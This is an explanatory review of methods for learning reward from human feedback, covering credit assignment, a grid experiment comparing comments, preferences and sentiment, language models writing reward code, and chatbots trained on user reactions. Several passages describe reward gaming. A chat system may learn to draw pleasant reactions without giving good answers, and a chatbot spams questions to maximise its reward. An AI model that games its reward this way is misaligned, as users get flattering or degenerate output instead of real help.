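Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much less favourable result for a different kind of score. In Emadi's model, an inspector sees only whether the finished product works, and each stage of production blurs the effects of earlier ones. Information about a stage then decays exponentially with the number of stages after it. In one example, each stage passes on 85% of the signal, and testing 10,000 finished wafers can reveal the quality of about the last 47 stages. With the other numbers unchanged, testing 100 would reveal only about the last 18.

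The two results apply to different kinds of comments. If a person watches the whole attempt and weighs every step, the score resembles the sum that Jia and colleagues assume. If the person comes home, looks at the table and comments on whether it is clean, Emadi's model is closer, and comments about the early steps are much more valuable. A sum also poorly describes tasks that one mistake can ruin. Emadi points out that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, gets 99 steps right on average but all 100 right only 37% of the time.

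### Dividing a score among the steps

Developers who train language models to carry out long tasks face the same problem. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts a task several times, and the program calculates how far each attempt's score lies above or below the group's average. It then applies that one number to everything the model wrote in the attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that a wrong action in the third turn can therefore get the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. The survey cites a programming benchmark on which attempts averaged about 64 turns. These errors in assigning credit tend to cancel over many attempts, but longer attempts make the signal noisier.

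A system can score each step without using the scores to divide credit among the steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, scores every step against a rubric but averages the scores into the reward for the whole attempt. Every step therefore gets the same credit, and *SeekJudge* leaves separate credit for each step to future work.

Other 2026 methods do divide the credit. *TrajEvolve* (2026) classifies each step as necessary or redundant once the attempt is over. It uses only two categories on the grounds that nobody can measure exactly how much a step contributed, but a program can check whether the step was needed. *TRACE* (2026) estimates credit for each turn without training another model to judge progress and without the heavy computation of replaying the rest of the attempt from each turn.

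*DRACO* (2026) is closest to the way people comment. A grader checks the attempt against a list of criteria and cites the steps each judgement is about. Steps that passed their criteria get more credit than steps that failed them, while the total for the attempt stays the same. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) similarly recommends using an overall score to determine how good an answer was compared with others, and specific criticism to determine which parts get the credit or blame.

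*DRACO* gives steps that no criterion cites the average quality of the cited ones, so for those steps it makes something like the uniform assumption. This approach would suit a comment such as "steps 3 and 4 were wrong, but you got there" better than Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic learner would, because that learner lowers the value of everything the teacher doesn't mention.

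## Sentiment, preferences and step-by-step labels in one experiment

*DRACO* divides an automated grader's judgement among the steps of an attempt, and a language model can divide a person's comment in a similar way. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested the resulting state-level labels on the same task as sentiment scores and preference comparisons, so the three can be compared directly.

### From a comment to labelled cells

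The task simulates a robot finding its way through a house. The agent takes ten steps on a grid of 5 × 10 cells, moving up or right each time. A person can see the grey path that the agent should follow, but the agent can't. Four household objects, such as a sofa or a toaster, serve as landmarks.

Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the path with the highest total reward under its current estimates.
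2. The person looks at this path and writes a comment.
3. A program combines the comment with the list of cells on the agent's path and the names and positions of the landmarks.
4. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiment, returns a list of cells and labels each one 1 (good) or 0 (bad).
5. The agent updates its reward estimates for those cells and plans its next path.

The researchers prompt the language model to first decide whether the comment describes the goal, gives an instruction or evaluates the path. These categories are similar to the three forms of feedback that Sumers and colleagues distinguished. The distinction matters for remarks such as "to the left of the lamp is good", which could be praise for a step the agent took or a suggested step for next time. The prompt also includes worked examples and requires a fixed output format. It labels cells by letter and number, as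 on a chessboard, because older models often confused the two numbers in coordinates like (2, 3).

One participant wrote that steps 1 and 2 were correct and added, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." The cell above the clock was b3, so b3 got a good label. If the language model also interpreted the rest correctly, the comment produced four good labels.

### Updating the reward for a cell

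For each cell, the agent keeps a beta distribution, which represents its uncertainty about the probability that the cell is good. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like running counts of good and bad labels. Its mean is

expected reward = α / (α + β)

Both parameters start at 0.5. A good label adds 1 to α, and a bad label adds 1 to β. (In an earlier version of the work, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback* (2024), the researchers write the parameters in the opposite order, but the calculation is the same.)

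| Labels so far | α | β | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| One good | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One bad | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Two good | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| One good, one bad | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The comment about the clock therefore raises the expected reward for b3 from 0.50 to 0.75. The agent then works backwards from the last step to find the path with the highest total, which is now more likely to go through b3.

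The first label for a cell has the largest effect. If the language model wrongly labels a good cell as bad, its expected reward falls to 0.25, below that of unmentioned cells, so the agent tends to avoid it. A later good label only brings the estimate back to 0.50, and four rounds leave little time for corrections.

### Six kinds of feedback on the same grid

The experiment had 26 participants, most of them university students, and eight target paths. Each person wrote comments for some of the paths. For the others, they either chose between two paths or gave an overall verdict on one. Some participants also got instructions on how to word their comments. Every run lasted four rounds, and the 193 runs with people produced 772 responses. Of these, 384 were free-form comments, averaging about 17 words.

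Two more conditions used true rewards instead of human feedback. In one, the agent was told whether each cell it visited was on the target path. In the other, it was told only the total reward for the whole path and applied that result to every cell.

The p-values in the table compare each condition with instructed text on the average number of steps off the target path after four rounds.

| Feedback | Runs | Exact path found | p-value |
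|---|---|---|---|
| True reward for each cell | 50 | 25.0% | 0.18 |
| Text, with writing instructions | 51 | 25.5% | – |
| Text, without instructions | 45 | 0% | 0.0009 |
| Preferences | 56 | 0% | 0.0024 |
| True reward for the whole path | 50 | 0% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sentiment | 41 | 0% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

(Exactly 50 runs can't give a rate of 25.0%, so one of those two figures must be approximate.)

When people were given instructions on how to write, text led to the exact path in 13 of 51 runs, about as often as true rewards for each cell did. Without instructions, text never led to the exact path, and its error did not differ significantly from that of preferences (p = 0.55). The advantage of text over preferences in this experiment therefore depended on the instructions.

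These p-values probably overstate the certainty. They come from Welch's t-test, which treats runs as independent, but each person contributed several runs. This hardly matters for sentiment, where the difference is very large, but the evidence for a gap between instructed text and preferences is weaker than the p-value of 0.0024 implies.

Preferences also did much better than sentiment (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁹), although neither led to a single exact path. One likely reason is that a preference can reward the better of two bad paths. Suppose path A has five of its ten cells on the target path and path B has three of its ten. They share four cells, two of them on the target path. If a person prefers A, the program gives a good label to the six cells that only A visited and a bad label to the six that only B visited. Three of the good labels and five of the bad ones are correct, so 8 of the 12 labels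 are correct. If a person sees only A and writes "it is horrible", all ten of its cells get a low score, including the five on the target path.

In the experiment, 63.7% of the labels from preferences were correct. Most of the sentiment feedback was negative, and only about 35% of the cells it marked as good were on the target path.

Labelling every cell on which two paths differ is a crude form of preference learning. Christiano and colleagues' reward model can assign different rewards to the steps where the paths differ, as long as each path's total reward fits people's choices. The grid results may therefore understate how well preference learning can work.

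They may also understate sentiment. The researchers asked the sentiment group only how good or bad the path was, with "amazing" and "it is horrible" as examples. They didn't invite descriptive feedback, such as a comment that the sofa was a bad place to go, so the experiment didn't test the kind of feedback that Sumers and colleagues' program matches to features.

### Coarse scores and noisy words

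The two conditions with true rewards help explain why sentiment did so badly. The whole-path score led to more than twice as many errors as the other condition. Neither condition involves people or language, so this difference comes only from how finely the feedback divides the path. A sentiment method would therefore have had serious trouble here even with perfect sentiment scores.

Sentiment did even worse than the true whole-path score (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵). This further loss comes partly from mistakes in scoring the words and partly from the words themselves. If four of the ten cells are right, the path gets credit for four under the true score, but a person may reasonably call it horrible.

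The same subtraction understates the language model's mistakes on instructed text. Only 70.6% of the model's labels were correct, yet the final error with instructed text was not significantly different from that with true rewards for each cell. People's comments can make up for wrong labels by naming good cells that the agent has never visited, while the true reward covers only the cells on its path. After the first comment, instructed text had reduced the error by 42%, more than the true rewards had, but the true rewards were slightly ahead by the fourth round.

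People's comments thus pointed to useful cells, which made up for many wrong labels. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by adding a condition in which a program correctly labels every cell a person mentions.

### What the writing instructions changed

Without instructions, people often wrote things that the language model couldn't use. One participant wrote, "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent can't see the path or the star. Others referred to earlier attempts, which were not in the prompt.

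People are asked not to compare attempts, mention the grey path or the star, or give moves such as "turn right". They are advised to say which states are good or bad, identifying them by step number or by position relative to the furniture.

This raised label accuracy by 19.1%. If the researchers mean percentage points, as they do when comparing text with preferences, accuracy without instructions was about 51.5%, barely better than a coin toss. Instructed comments were also the only kind of feedback with more positive labels than negative ones. Positive labels are especially useful here because most cells are off the target path, so ruling one out leaves many others to try.

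The instructions also made people's comments more alike. The average similarity between the labels from two people's comments rose from 0.10 to 0.22. Similarity here is the number of labels the two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If two people's comments each produce ten labels and four are the same, the similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. Agreement was still low, but two people can mention different cells without contradicting each other.

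Language models also agreed more when given instructions. When five models labeled the same comments, at least three agreed on 48.5% of the labels without instructions and 73.3% with them. Agreement is a useful check on accuracy, since 84% of the labels that all five models produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced.

The researchers also tested how often different language models led to the exact path:

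| Language model | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Sonar | 15.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 25.5% | 0% |
| o1 | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| Sonar Reasoning | 31.4% | 4.4% |

Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, did slightly better with instructions than any model did without them. With instructions, it left the agent off the path for an average of 4.7 steps, close to the 4.5 for Sonar Reasoning without them.

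The differences among the stronger models are small, since 31.4% is only three more successful runs than 25.5%. The researchers also reused comments that people had written about the GPT-4o agent's paths, so nobody could respond to the other agents' mistakes. Newer models would probably misread fewer comments, but no model can find the grey path from a comment that only says to follow it.

Participants who chose between paths saw one example but got no comparable advice. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants get help with such choices by reading an explanation before a set of ten comparisons. The explanation names the feature the robot still has to learn about, such as the laptop on the table. A fairer test of text against preferences would help both groups.

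### A robot arm and a Rubik's Cube

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried their method on tasks with too many states to keep a separate estimate for each. In the first, a simulated two-jointed arm has to keep its fingertip close to a red ball. The commenter watches a 50-frame video with a time counter and coloured circles as landmarks, and can write comments such as "The movement from frame 4 to 8 is wrong."

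The language model receives the comment, the positions of the circles and the arm's position and speed in each frame, but not the position of the ball. It returns arm states labeled good or bad. If it leaves part of a state blank, the program fills the gap with values from states the arm has already visited. A small neural network then learns to predict the labels, so it can estimate rewards for states that nobody has commented on.

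Ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40%. With ten comparisons, the arm at first kept repeating a fully bent position. The reward model trained on comments gave high rewards only near the ball, while the one trained on comparisons gave them over large areas. The true reward worked better than either reward model.

In the second task, an agent had ten moves to make an orange X on the front of a Rubik's Cube. It succeeded after ten rounds of comments, but ten comparisons brought no meaningful improvement. The agent also failed with the true reward, which gives points for each correct square. It stayed stuck on a pattern with three of the five squares orange, even after the researchers adjusted its learning rate.

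The comments make the cube result less surprising. All ten state the goal, in words such as "The goal is to have 5 orange squares in the shape of an X," so the language model could label the finished pattern as good from the first round. It is useful for people to be able to state the goal, which they cannot do by choosing between two videos, but these comments describe a goal more than they criticize an attempt.

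When the goal was the Italian flag instead, five comments led to nearly twice the reward of five comparisons. The final reward was 6.67 out of a possible 7.88. The researchers suggest that the commenter was satisfied with seeing a flag on the cube, even though the agent would have scored higher by making it sooner.

One of the researchers wrote the comments in both the arm and the cube tests. Someone who designed the prompt knows what the language model can interpret, and the grid experiment shows how much that matters. Ten comparisons is also very few for preference learning, since Christiano and colleagues used 700 on their simulated robots.

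The method also needs a new prompt for each environment that explains what the states mean and gives examples. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compare this to writing a reward function by hand. Prompting takes less work in one respect, because the same cube prompt served for both the X and the flag, while each pattern would need its own reward function.

### How much one comparison can reveal

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues explain the weak results for preferences by saying that a comparison carries at most one bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If one answer has probability p, the information in bits is

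H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 but only 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, so asking which of two paths is better reveals little if the answer is easy to predict. Mistakes reduce the information further. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even the best question yields only about 0.71 bits.

The claim is therefore correct for a single choice between two options. On the grid, an agent that starts in a corner and never walks into a wall has 385 possible paths. Four choices allow only 2⁴ = 16 different sets of answers, so a learner can end up with at most 16 different guesses. If all paths are equally likely, it will find the right one at most 16/385, or about 4%, of the time. No preference method limited to four such choices could have matched the 25.5% for instructed text, so the result of 0% in 56 runs is weak evidence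 against preference learning in general.

The program in the grid experiment produced many labels from each choice, but the limit still applies because labels that all come from one answer contain at most one bit of information in total.

The limit does not explain every failure in the table. A true score for the whole path can take 11 values, from 0 to 10, so four scores have 11⁴ = 14,641 possible combinations. In principle, that is far more than enough to identify one path out of 385. The agent still never found that path, because it applied each score to every cell and lost most of the information.

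A person can also reveal more than one bit per comparison. With "tie" as a third option, an answer can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The time taken to choose is informative too. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, and that people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information when preferences are strong, which is when the choice itself is easiest to predict and so carries the least information. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times in the same way to train reward models.

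People can also compare more than two attempts at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a display that sorts an agent's attempts into groups of similar behaviour. A user picks two groups and says which is closer to what they want, so each choice produces several preferences. In an evaluation with experts, this method produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs in the same amount of time.

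### Counting minutes instead of questions

The grid experiment gave every method four rounds, but writing a comment may take much longer than choosing between two pictures. Suppose a 17-word comment takes 30 seconds and a choice takes five. The time for four comments would then allow 24 choices. Since 2⁹ = 512, nine choices could identify one path out of 385 if every pair were perfectly selected and every answer were correct. Preferences might therefore do much better if every method got the same amount of time, although people make mistakes and a program can't always find a pair that splits the remaining paths in half.

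Commenting on robot videos can be faster than comparing them, because people spend much of their time watching. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked ten people to teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. For each query, people either watched two attempts and chose one, or watched one attempt and typed a comment such as "move farther from the stove". Comments took 11.3% less time per query than comparisons, including the typing.

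Yang and colleagues trained a program to represent attempts and remarks as lists of numbers in the same space. Adding the numbers for a remark to those for an attempt gives numbers that represent an imagined attempt with the correction made. The reward model learns to prefer the imagined attempt to the original, as if the person had compared the two.

The program also learns from which correction a person chooses to give. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the program assumes that moving away from the stove would help more than any other correction. This is similar to the pragmatic reasoning in the flight-booking game, and it lets the program get several comparisons from one sentence.

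Participants' average ratings were 23.9% higher for the method that used comments. Nine of the ten found it time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments. The researchers first had to train the comment method on recorded attempts paired with sentences describing how the attempts differed, and it can't handle remarks about objects missing from those recordings.

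Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) measured effort as well as time in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. Ten people with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave feedback on its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Commenting took them 6 minutes 16 seconds on average. When making comparisons, they completed about 41 of a possible 153 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. They rated commenting as less demanding than making comparisons on every measure of workload.

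A program that selected only the most informative pairs would have needed fewer comparisons, so the difference in time is partly due to the study's design. A questionnaire with fixed options was faster than either method, at 4 minutes 10 seconds. Nobody completed the comparisons, so Shankar and colleagues did not compare how well the robot behaved after each kind of feedback. Their study is good evidence that comments can be less tiring, but not that they lead to better behaviour.

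A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of people's time, let each choose its questions well, and measure the resulting behaviour and the effort. It should also count the work of writing prompts or collecting training data, which may be worthwhile for a robot with thousands of owners but not for a single task.

### Adding words to a comparison

A person can also explain their choice in writing. In *PREDILECT* (2024), for example, GPT-4 picks out the parts of the attempt that the explanation refers to.

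Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities on which they compare two attempts at a task. For example, if a robot puts toast on a plate with its fingers in one attempt, and uses a spatula but drops the toast in the other, people can prefer the first for care and the second for hygiene without deciding which is better overall. People gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of attempts at this task, or about five per pair. Each judgement took about half as long as an overall preference because people watched the videos only once for all five.

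Five judgements per pair would give the method an unfair advantage if the researchers had matched only the number of pairs. They therefore also tested overall preferences with the same number of judgements. In a simulated task that involved putting objects into containers, this reduced the advantage considerably:

| Feedback | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 73% |
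| Overall preferences, same number of judgements | 79% |
| Separate judgements on named qualities | 84% |

The remaining gap of five points is smaller than the standard error of either result, so it could easily be due to chance. In another task, where the robot had to put a nut on a peg quickly, the advantage was large even with equal numbers of judgements. All the fast attempts in the recordings were on the wrong peg, and the attempts on the right peg were slow. Separate judgements let the robot learn speed from the first group and the correct peg from the second, and it became faster on the right peg than any recorded attempt.

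Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained a reward model to prefer attempts in which a robot picked up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red, so the choices fitted "prefer red" just as well as "prefer larger". The same difficulty arises when two states always occur together. More comparisons of the same kind can't resolve it, but one remark that the cube is larger can.

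Their method splits the numerical representation of each attempt into a part that matches the stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to account for the choice. When the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained only on choices about this task, without reasons, picked the better attempt 54% of the time, close to guessing. Adding data from a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy to 60% without reasons and 82% with them. When only a quarter of the choices came with reasons, accuracy was still 78%.

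A simpler way of using the same reasons gave only 62%, so collecting explanations isn't enough if the program can't connect them to the right feature. A program also generated the reasons, and in the main version of this test every reason was that the cube was larger. Real explanations would be vaguer, and some would be wrong.

Asking people to explain their choices may help even if no program ever processes the explanations. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) had people compare videos of robots and reports that their choices became more accurate when they had to justify them in writing.

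## Language models that write and revise reward code

When people explain what was wrong with an attempt, they often state a rule, such as "keep the torso upright". If the reward function is a short program, a language model can write that rule into the code. A comment then leads to a new version of the program instead of a score, a preference or a state-level label. Three papers from 2023 tried this with GPT-4.

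### Getting a robot to let go of a cube

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, used this loop:

1. A person describes the task in a sentence or two, such as stacking cube A on cube B.
2. GPT-4 receives the description and a list of what the program can measure, such as the cubes' positions and how far the gripper is open. It then writes a reward function.
3. A computer runs the code, and GPT-4 corrects any errors.
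4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with this reward function.
5. The person watches videos of the robot and comments on them.
6. GPT-4 receives the old code, a description of what the robot did and the comment. It writes a new version, and training starts again.

In the stacking task, the first program gave the robot about 3 points per step for holding cube A in place on top of cube B. It gave 5 points once the cube was stable and the robot had let go. The robot stacked the cube but kept holding it. Letting go could eventually earn a higher reward, but the reward dropped to 1 or less while the cube was still moving, and stayed there if the cube fell.

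The commenter wrote, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." GPT-4 then changed the reward to 10 points for a stable cube that the robot had released and about 5 for one it was still holding. This raised the advantage of letting go from 2 points to about 5, and the robot began to succeed some of the time.

GPT-4 also added a line meant to give the robot 3 points for letting go of the cube and subtract 3 for holding on. But the line appears to be inside a block that runs only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot can never earn the bonus. This did little harm, because another line already rewarded letting go, but it shows that code can run without errors and still not do what its author intended.

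The researchers wrote the comments themselves, after looking only at the videos and a graph of the success rate. They gave two rounds of comments on six starting programs. GPT-4 had written three of these after seeing an expert's reward function for another task, and three without seeing one. Comments raised the success rate from 0 to nearly 100% in the first group and helped less in the second. One comment asked for a "denser reward", a technical term that most robot owners would not use.

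Xie and colleagues also asked a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, without specifying which way up. It lay the wrong way up, and after they commented on this, a new reward function fixed the mistake. This is a single example, but a person notices this type of mistake at once and might not think to rule it out beforehand.

### Keeping a running robot upright

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. GPT-4's first reward function was based mainly on forward speed, and the robot learned to move in squat jumps. Four comments followed:

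| Subject of the comment | Change to the reward function |
|---|---|
| The robot does squat jumps | Adds rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping |
| It walks like a duck, with its torso very low | Doubles the weight on an upright torso, and adds a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height |
| It hops on one foot | Adds penalties for uneven use of the legs and fast rotation, but drops both height terms |
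| The penalty for a low torso is missing | Restores the penalty, but not the reward for height |

The second comment asked for "upright running". In simplified form, the reward function before it was:

```
reward = speed + upright + other_terms
```

Afterwards it was:

```
reward = speed + 2 * upright + other_terms
if torso_height < 1.0:
    reward = -1
reward = reward + torso_height
```

`other_terms` stands for the parts that stayed the same, such as the penalty for using energy. `upright` is 1 when the torso points straight up, however close it is to the ground.

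Suppose the robot can either walk like a duck at a speed of 4 with its torso at a height of 0.8, or run at a speed of 3 with its torso at 1.3. Its torso points straight up in both cases, and the other terms are equal, so they are left out.

| Reward function | Duck walk | Upright run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the comment | 5 | 4 |
| With only the `upright` weight doubled | 6 | 5 |
| After all the changes | −0.2 | 6.3 |

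Doubling the weight on `upright` is the most literal response to the comment, but in this example only the height terms change which gait earns more reward. If GPT-4 had changed only the weight, it would have followed the person's wording without achieving what they wanted. The new terms also raise the reward for standing still from 1 to 3.3 per step, so a revision that fixes one fault can make another behaviour more rewarding.

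A less visible problem is that the penalty for jumping appears to use the wrong measurements. It checks two numbers that are supposed to show whether the feet are touching the ground. Judging by the order of the simulator's measurements, these numbers are forces at two joints, and the foot sensors come later in the list. If so, the penalty would have had almost no effect, which may help explain why the robot later hopped.

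Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with the comments and one of the best robot from their automatic method, which had optimized only for speed. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower.

This is the best evidence from the three papers that comments can add something a numerical goal leaves out, because the judges had no part in the research. But it covers only one task and one pair of robots. The researchers also tried to keep technical knowledge out of the comments, yet whoever wrote the fourth comment had noticed that the code lacked a penalty. Someone who only watched the videos could not have raised the problem until the duck walk returned.

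### Corrections that take effect at once

In these two systems, every comment requires a new round of training. On the benchmark that includes cube stacking, Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train each policy. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this wait with a planner, which repeatedly simulates the next few moments and picks the actions with the highest total reward. A new reward function changes the robot's behaviour without retraining, so the person can comment again right away.

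Their language model does not write reward functions from scratch. It first describes the desired movement by filling in a template, then sets the targets and weights in a fixed list of terms:

reward = −Σ weight × (measured value − target)²

Suppose a four-legged robot has raised a paw to its target height of 0.2 metres, so the reward term for paw height is 0, its maximum. If the person says "Lift it even higher", the language model might change the target to 0.3 metres. With a weight of 2, keeping the paw at 0.2 metres would then make the term −2 × 0.1² = −0.02, so the planner raises the paw.

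"Higher" means higher than before, so the language model needs to know the previous target. Relative comments like this one, or the feedback on the virtual dog, cause problems when a program stores them as fixed scores, but the comparison with the last attempt is useful when a program revises the existing reward function.

Yu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of teaching twice, each time with four instructions they wrote themselves. In one demonstration, a four-legged robot learned to moonwalk on its hind legs. The first request for a moonwalk wasn't enough, so they explained that the robot should walk backwards while its feet swing as if it were going forwards, and gave a speed. In the other, a robot hand put an apple in a drawer. Most of the instructions added new steps, such as closing the drawer, so this demonstration provides little evidence about learning from criticism. Neither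 demonstration included a study with other users.

### When an automatic score guides the revisions

The best-known results from these papers do not involve human comments on the robot's behaviour. Xie and colleagues found that, without human feedback, GPT-4's reward functions worked about as well as experts' or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Yu and colleagues fixed the instructions in advance and solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model chose from ready-made skills.

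Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions at a time, trained a policy with each, and scored the policies with a formula supplied for the task. GPT-4 then revised the best reward function, for five rounds in all. The resulting reward functions outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This shows that a language model can improve a reward function when it has a reliable measure of success, but people usually turn to comments because they lack one.

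Between rounds, GPT-4 normally received a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training. In a test where it received only the overall success score, performance fell by 28.6% on average over one group of tasks. GPT-4 could tell from the score whether the reward function worked, but not which part to change. A comment such as "the torso is very low" gives more specific information about what to fix.

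### Newer sources of correction

According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later methods differ mainly in what prompts a revision, and several don't need a person to prompt it. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one component writes and checks the code and another evaluates it automatically. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this avoids training a new policy after every revision. The same survey covers PROF (2025), which extends reward writing to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

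Other methods still involve people but ask them for something other than comments. In *REvolve* (2024), ten people per round each judged 20 pairs of videos, and their preferences helped determine which reward functions were kept. In ELEMENTAL, a 2025 method described in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a model that can process images writes the features, and inverse reinforcement learning then builds a reward from them. This division of work makes sense if language models are better at identifying what matters than at deciding how much it matters.

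In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot and correctly chose forward speed, uprightness and height. But it penalized the robot for walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a mistake in this task. The researchers chose not to revise the code and instead trained a second reward model, the residual, to correct its output. In one case the written reward favoured staying still, so the residual first had to cancel this out. If someone watching had said that the robot was allowed to go faster, the language model might have fixed the speed limit in one revision.

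These methods save people's time, but they provide little evidence of how well untrained people can improve a reward function by commenting. The 2023 experiments are also too limited to show this, because researchers wrote the comments in two of the three papers and each paper covers only one or two tasks.

### Compared with a sentiment score

A sentiment score would discard most of the information in these comments. In the comment about the duck walk, the person acknowledged that the legs alternated but complained about the low torso. GPT-4 used both parts, keeping the reward for alternating legs and changing the terms for posture.

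A reward function written as code also applies to every state, including those the robot has never visited, so nobody has to divide the comment among the steps of the attempt. The learning algorithm still has to work out which actions lead to a higher torso, but it gets a separate reward at each step.

People can also read the code, and a programmer can correct a wrong number directly. But the mistakes in the release bonus and the jumping penalty are easy to overlook. Most robot owners can't read code, so the practical way for them to check the reward is still to watch the robot.

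Simple coding errors are the smaller problem. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs without an example to follow, 13% of the programs had an error, such as referring to a measurement that did not exist. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 reduced the error rate to nearly zero, and current models write much better code.

Missing measurements are harder to deal with. If a robot has no measurement of how dirty a table is, a language model can't write a correct reward for cleaning it, however clear the comment. It may reward the number of wiping movements instead, and the robot will then wipe tables that are already clean. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* makes the general point that reward code can be precise but still misaligned with the intended behaviour. A reward model trained on images could in principle learn what a dirty table looks like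 from people's choices.

### Criticizing results instead of stating goals

One objection to writing rewards from language is that people are better at criticizing a result than at stating a goal. Someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to tell it to pull the handle and not the edge of the door. Yu and colleagues also point out that some goals, such as walking gracefully, are hard to put into words.

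This objection is strong against writing the reward function only once, but much weaker against revising it repeatedly, which needs only a rough goal at the start and then relies on criticism. Someone who can't define graceful walking may still be able to say that the steps are too heavy. The person giving feedback on the humanoid objected in turn to squat jumps, a duck walk and hopping, without having to define good running.

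But this works only for faults that people notice. A video may not show that a motor is overheating, or that the robot would knock over a glass if there were one on the table. Revisions can also undo earlier corrections, as happened with the low torso. A developer could guard against this by checking each new version against a list of all past complaints.

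## Using people's replies to train chat systems

The people who commented on robots in these experiments knew they were teaching. Users of a chat system also react to what it writes, with "thanks", "haha" or "that's wrong", but usually because they want something from it. Because these reactions are free to collect and plentiful, developers have tried to turn them into rewards. However, the system may learn to draw pleasant reactions without giving good answers.

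### Emojis, laughter and votes

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 small chatbots online and let people talk to them about anything. They collected 46,061 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response, and kept 45,179 after removing profanity and unusable messages. They then trained new bots on this fixed collection, a method called offline reinforcement learning, so that they could test each bot before users talked to it. A bot that learns from live conversations can pick up whatever people teach it, and Microsoft had to delete one within a day in 2016.

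The researchers scored users' sentiment with DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which emojis they contain. It gives each message a probability for each of 64 emojis. The researchers chose a weight for each emoji and added up the weighted probabilities. They measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol". They also scored the bots' behaviour, such as how often the bots asked questions or repeated themselves.

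The researchers tried about 30 of these scores. Users could also vote responses up or down with a button, and the researchers kept the eight scores that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. Conversation length failed this test, although earlier work had treated long conversations as a sign of engagement. The researchers therefore still needed the votes, at least to choose which scores to trust.

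### A penalty for drifting from ordinary language

A bot's state is the conversation so far, and its action is the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. An enormous number of possible responses therefore have no human reaction in the collected data, and the agent has to estimate their rewards. Because it picks the response with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. An agent that learns live would discover the error by trying the response, but an offline agent can't try it.

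One reward function gave the chatbot 0.5 points for using a question word and 0.5 for using a question mark. An agent trained only to maximize reward answered a greeting with questions until it reached the program's length limit, and these soon included "where did you say to me?"

Jaques and colleagues therefore penalized the agent for drifting from a pretrained language model. For each word, the agent maximizes

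reward / c + log p(word) − log π(word)

Here p is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the word at that point in the conversation, and π is the probability that the agent assigns to it. A smaller c gives the reward more weight, and the researchers set it to 2. On average, the last two terms equal the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices have moved from the pretrained model's.

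When the agent makes only one choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each option's original probability by exp(reward / c) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the pretrained model is 100 times as likely to write a sensible reply as a garbled question, and only the question earns a point. The policy multiplies the question's probability by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, so the sensible reply is still about 61 times as likely. Without the penalty, the agent would always write the garbled question.

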